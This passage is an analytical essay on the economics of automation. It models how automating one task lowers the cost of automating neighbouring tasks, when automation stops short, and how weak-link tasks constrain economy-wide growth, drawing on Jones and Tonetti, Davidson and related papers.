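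Staff have responded by building tools that make agents' work easier to follow and by monitoring the systems the agents run in. These and similar kinds of "meta-work" grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Some of this is new work created by automation, and it will grow with every task that agents take over. But a tool that picks out the few invoices that need a second check could do the same for payments, so checking the second task would take less work than checking the first. Wilmers and colleagues report that output per person rose as employees adopted AI tools, but this doesn't show how much attention each additional task required.

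## When automation spreads and when it stops short

Automating one task may make nearby tasks cheaper to automate, but a firm will still leave the next task to people if automating it costs too much even after the saving. How far automation spreads therefore depends on how large the saving is compared with the differences in automation cost between tasks.

### The condition for a chain reaction

Let *b* be the benefit of automating a task, *c*ⱼ the cost of automating task *j* on its own, and *s* the saving from each neighbour that machines already do. If machines do *n* of its neighbours, the firm automates task *j* when

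*b* ≥ *c*ⱼ − *s* × *n*

Automating one more neighbour changes the decision only if

*c*ⱼ − *s* × (*n* + 1) ≤ *b* < *c*ⱼ − *s* × *n*

In other words, task *j* must be too expensive at the moment, but by no more than *s*.

Now suppose each newly automated task has *k* neighbours that people still do, and a fraction *p* of them are this close to being worthwhile. One automation then sets off *R* = *k* × *p* others on average, those set off *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the average total, including the first task, is

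1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

This gives two tasks if *R* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the reaction can continue until few suitable tasks are left. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for infections.

When tasks form a simple line and automation spreads in one direction, each automated task can trigger only the next one, so *R* can't exceed 1 and a single expensive task stops the spread. A shared record can make many tasks cheaper to automate at once. If each automation lowers the cost of automating four other tasks, and 30% of those become worth automating as a result, *R* is 1.2. Spillovers from shared data or software connections are therefore more likely to set off a large chain reaction than spillovers that reach only the next task in line.

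### Ten tasks in a line

In one example, a firm has ten tasks in a line that cost 3, 5, 4, 6, 9, 5, 4, 7, 6 and 5 thousand dollars to automate. Each automated neighbour cuts a task's cost by $2,000. Automating any task brings the same benefit, which rises over time, for example because wages rise. The firm considers one task at a time and automates it if the benefit at least covers the cost.

| Benefit per task | Automated without spillover | Automated with spillover | With spillover, if the fifth task costs 12 |
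|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At a benefit of 3, only the first task is worth automating on its own. Automating it lowers the cost of the second from 5 to 3, and automating the second lowers the cost of the third from 4 to 2. Automation stops short of the fourth task, which still costs 4. At a benefit of 5, the firm automates everything, including the fifth task, whose two automated neighbours have cut its cost from 9 to 5. Without the spillover, the firm would not automate the fifth task until the benefit reached 9.

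If the fifth task costs 12 to automate, the firm has still automated the other nine when the benefit is 5, but it doesn't automate the fifth until the benefit reaches 8. If the benefit rises by 1 a year, that takes three more years, which is probably longer than someone would expect after watching the count go from three to six to nine. If the hardest task were at the end of the line, it would have only one neighbour, and the firm wouldn't automate it until the benefit reached 10.

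The saving of 2 is large compared with the average cost of 5.4. If each automated neighbour cut a task's cost by only 0.5, the firm would automate one task at a benefit of 3, four at 4 and six at 5, almost the same as without any spillover. It would automate the last task at a benefit of 8, compared with 9 without spillover.

A firm that plans ahead automates sooner. When the benefit per task is slightly above 4, the eighth task isn't worth automating by itself, because it costs 5 even with the seventh automated. But automating the eighth, ninth and tenth together costs 5 + 4 + 3 = 12, slightly less than their combined benefit. A firm that plans ahead would therefore have automated nine of the original ten tasks at this point, instead of six. Planning this way is harder when the three tasks belong to different departments, because the department responsible for the eighth task pays more than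 it gains.

### What makes the remaining tasks harder

The example assumes that automation only ever makes other tasks cheaper to automate. Several things work in the opposite direction.

Machines usually take the routine cases first and leave people the exceptions. Suppose an office handles 100 invoices a day, of which 90 take a clerk two minutes each and ten take 12 minutes each. Software for the routine ones handles 90% of the invoices but saves only 60% of the time. Each kind of remaining problem is also rare, so automating it saves little. If a program to fix one kind costs $5,000 and the problem comes up once a day, the program saves about $5 a day at the median clerk's wage and pays for itself in roughly four years. If the problem comes up once a week, payback takes about 20 years. A general AI agent shortens these payback times a lot if it can handle many kinds of problem without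 a separate program for each.

People also lose practice at the work that automation takes over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described industrial plants where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Designers automated what they could and left operators the rest, which was often the hardest part. Operators who rarely ran the plant by hand lost the skill to do it, although they needed that skill most in an emergency. The first operators had often learned on manual plants, but their successors would not have that experience.

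Lost practice makes staff worse at a task without making it harder for a machine, so it could either slow further automation or speed it up. Staff who have forgotten how to do the work can't explain the rules to a developer or notice when a new system gets them wrong. But the firm also has more reason to replace staff who have become less reliable. Lost practice probably slows automation most where a mistake is dangerous and a competent person has to be ready to take over.

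Old systems can also use formats that don't suit the next machine. In the ten-task line, suppose the machine for the seventh task stores its records in a form that adds 2 to the cost of automating the eighth, instead of saving 2. At a benefit of 5, the firm automates nine tasks and leaves out the eighth, which costs 7 + 2 − 2 = 7. This raises the benefit needed for full automation from 5 to 7. The firm could replace the machine for the seventh task, but it would then have paid twice to automate that task.

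### Why it can be cheapest to automate part of a task

Even without these obstacles, automating only part of a task can be cheapest because near-perfect accuracy is expensive. Li and colleagues work out how much of a task a firm should automate.

Their model treats a visual task as a process of ruling out possibilities. It measures the uncertainty that remains with entropy, which for *n* equally likely answers is the natural logarithm of *n*. The share of human work that AI saves is

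*r* = (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty after AI) / (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty allowed at the end)

Suppose a biologist has to identify an animal from 500 equally likely species without error. If AI narrows the choice to five, it saves (ln 500 − ln 5)/ln 500, or 74% of the work. Psychology experiments support the assumption that people take longer to choose when there is more uncertainty, though many of these experiments involve much simpler decisions. Full automation (*r* = 1) means that AI is as accurate as a typical worker, not that it is perfect.

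To estimate what accuracy costs, the researchers trained an existing image-recognition model for new tasks in 80 different set-ups, which gave 4,000 observations. They varied the number of possible answers from 2 to 500, the number of training images from 13 to 1,300 per answer, and the model's size from about 7,000 to 88 million parameters. The resulting formula gives the share of human work saved at two scales of training:

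| Task | Small scale | Medium scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 possible answers | 80% | 91% |
| 500 possible answers | 35% | 75% |

The medium scale uses four times as many images and about 100 times as much computation, because the model is larger and training takes more steps. For the simple task, the extra training only cuts the remaining human work from 20% to 9%.

An invented example shows why a firm might stop there. Suppose the visual work would cost $1 million in wages over the system's lifetime, and training at the small scale costs $500. Training at the medium scale costs about $50,000 and saves another $107,000, so it is worthwhile. Another hundredfold increase in scale would cost $5 million and save at most another $89,000.

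### Do cheaper AI and spillovers change the result?

In this example, the firm would automate further if training became more than fifty times cheaper. Epoch AI cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for language models every eight months. At that rate, a fiftyfold reduction would take about four years. Progress may be slower for the small, specialised models in the experiment. But the accuracy of a typical worker is a fixed target, so if costs keep falling, partial automation may well be temporary.

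Spreading the cost over more users has a similar effect. The next table shows how the researchers' model divides the pay for visual work that AI could technically do, depending on how many users share one system:

| One system serves | Fully automated | Partly automated | Not automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole US economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

Most firms are too small to build their own system, and a supplier to the whole economy can afford nearly full accuracy, so partial automation is not the most common outcome in either row. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass quotes Fleming as expecting full automation of only "a relatively small number of tasks", but the paper's own results support this only if every firm builds its own system. Most firms now buy general AI from a few large suppliers, which is closer to the second row.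 *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence on scale into a general theory of automation.

Even with one supplier for the whole economy, the automated visual work would account for less than 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual. This limit applies to the technology studied in the paper, not to AI in general. The paper's survey of workers also dates from late 2023.

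The effect of a spillover depends on which cost it lowers. A shared software connection lowers the fixed cost of starting, which could lead a firm to automate part of a task it would otherwise have left alone. But the connection doesn't make the last few points of accuracy any cheaper, so it gives the firm no reason to go from partial to full automation. Standardisation can lower both the fixed cost and the cost of accuracy. If automating invoice entry reduces 500 invoice layouts to two, the next program has far fewer possibilities to rule out. In the experiment, having two possible answers instead of 500 made more difference than increasing computation a hundredfold. The small-scale system saved 80% of the work on the simple task, which had two answers, while the medium-scale system saved only 75% on the hard task, which had 500.

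### How much past growth came from automation

The tasks that machines can't yet do have a disproportionately large effect on the economy as a whole. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much these weak links have held back US growth and how long they will continue to do so.

They look at total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it. In US private business, it grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. They split this growth into two parts:

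Productivity growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people)

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

General improvement covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity across all tasks. It comes out at about zero because automation explains the growth in output per worker. When machines take over some tasks, the same workers can concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets more labour even if nobody works any better.

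In the model, a firm gains nothing at the moment it automates a task, because it switches exactly when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. It gains afterwards, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. But a large spillover could suddenly make a machine much cheaper than a worker, and the firm would then gain immediately.

In a counterfactual where machines kept improving but took over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth would have disappeared. The tasks that people still did would have limited the gains from better machines.

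The main weakness is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true pace was half as fast, the estimated minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. General improvement could then explain almost all of the growth, so this result needs a better data source.

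### How much weak links limit the gains

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, of 0.3. One reason to think σ is below 1 is that computers have become vastly cheaper and more common, yet their share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing could easily substitute for other tasks, that share should have risen.

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *S* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

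(1/(1 − *S*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

With σ at 0.3, perfectly automating cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate at half of all labour, would raise output by only 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the same 19% gain from a later article by Jones, but for replacing half of all inputs. That result matches σ = 0.2.

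The assumption that nothing else changes is a strong one, because it leaves the replaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the labour available for those jobs would double, and the gain in the σ = 0.3 case would be about 48%. Many office workers would be poor electricians at first, so the true gain is probably between the table's figure and 48%. The table is a better guide to the first years after a sudden change than to the long run.

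### How slowly growth accelerates

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation raises output, which funds more research, and the research improves machines at every task. This spillover is very general, because automating any task eventually makes all the others cheaper to automate.

If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

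These figures are preliminary. In the January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti put the 2060 gain at 19% instead of 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports 13% growth by 2040 in a newer version of the fast case.

The researchers also vary what happens to the last tasks. In one case machines eventually do every task, in another they never do 3% of tasks, and in the third their share keeps rising but never reaches 100%. When automation continues at its historical pace, growth is almost identical in all three cases for the next 75 years. So even a long record of steady growth wouldn't show whether automation will ever be complete.

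Jones and Tonetti's rule of thumb for the strength of the feedback gives a rough idea of what a local spillover could add:

Feedback ≈ (rate at which people improve + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth rate

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With the historical figures, the feedback is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1. If the feedback is above 1, growth eventually explodes. By this rule, a spillover that raised the automation rate from 1.7% to 2% a year would be enough to cause an explosion, though it could still be very far off. In the fast case, the feedback is about 2 and the explosion takes around 40 years.

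Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that research in this model improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim it at the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't separate AI research from other research, so it can't include AI that speeds up its own development. Both criticisms of the model's timing seem right to me, and they suggest faster growth than the model predicts.

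Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% growth by 2040, mainly because of a forecast that robots will match typical workers at general physical work by about 2030. If so, σ would matter much less, because the remaining weak links would be inputs like energy rather than human labour. This is a disagreement about when machines will be able to do the hardest tasks, and data that end in 2023 or earlier can't settle it.

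### Growth without full automation

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model assumes that AI will eventually do every cognitive task. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* tests what happens without that assumption. It puts a ceiling on the share of tasks that AI can ever do and leaves the rest of the model unchanged:

| Ceiling on automation | Fastest yearly growth of the world economy | Time with growth of at least 10% |
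|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | No end |
| 95% | 71% | About 47 years |
| 80% | 44% | About 14 years |
| 60% | 23% | About 10 years |
| 40% | 12% | About 5 years |
| 20% | 6% | None |

Growth eventually comes back down because of the tasks that AI never does, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, but the economy can first grow extremely fast for years or decades.

The two models differ mainly in how quickly automation happens. Suppose automating 80% of tasks makes the economy five times as large, because all workers can move to the other 20%. This adds 1.6% a year to growth if it takes a century and 17% a year if it takes ten years, though the total gain is limited to the same fivefold increase either way.

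Another version of the model has no ceiling, but some tasks are much harder to automate than the rest. If the hardest 10% of tasks need up to nine more orders of magnitude of training compute, the time between growth first reaching 10% and full automation rises from five years to 15. Growth sometimes peaks before automation is complete.

These results share the weaknesses of the 2023 model, including its fixed training requirements and lack of adoption delays. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that bottlenecks need not prevent very fast growth. In its simulation, full automation of software research together with 5% automation elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years, and bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough.

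### Gradual, sudden or incomplete

Whether automation is gradual, sudden or incomplete depends mostly on a few assumptions:

| Assumption | Gradual | Sudden | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of automating the remaining tasks | Widely spread | Bunched just above the benefit | Far above the benefit for at least one task |
| Spillovers | Small, or confined to the next task | Large, or shared by many tasks | Too small to make the hardest task worthwhile |
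| Adoption | Firms act at different times | Firms act together and quickly | Law or customers keep people in some tasks |

Automation can happen suddenly even when AI improves gradually. Krass describes an MIT study of more than 3,000 text-based tasks, which found that AI was improving across a broad range of tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps from failure to success. In the ten-task line, the benefit also rises steadily, but the firm automates four tasks at once when the benefit reaches 5.

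Sudden changes within workflows can still add up to a smooth rise nationally, as with AI chains. A sudden change everywhere would require many workflows to reach the threshold together. This could happen if they all use the same few AI models and a new release makes the same difficult task worth automating in all of them. Even then, some offices would take longer than others to install it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known driverless race in 2005.

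Automation can stop short permanently, or it can continue very slowly, as in the power-law tail in *Data-Driven Automation*. Legal barriers could last indefinitely. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* describes how several US state bar associations threatened the start-up DoNotPay with criminal charges when it planned to have AI advise someone live in court. Customers may also prefer people to machines. Expensive buildings still employ doormen, although automatic doors are common. Automating nearby tasks doesn't help in these cases, because the obstacle isn't the cost of the machine.

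How much incomplete automation raises output depends on whether people can move to the tasks that remain. Gans quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that if AI does 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". Suppose ten people each do one task in the ten-task line, and machines take over every task except the fifth. If all ten people can do the fifth task, the firm can produce up to ten times as much. If only one of them has the skill or licence to do it, the firm produces no more than before, though it needs nine fewer people.
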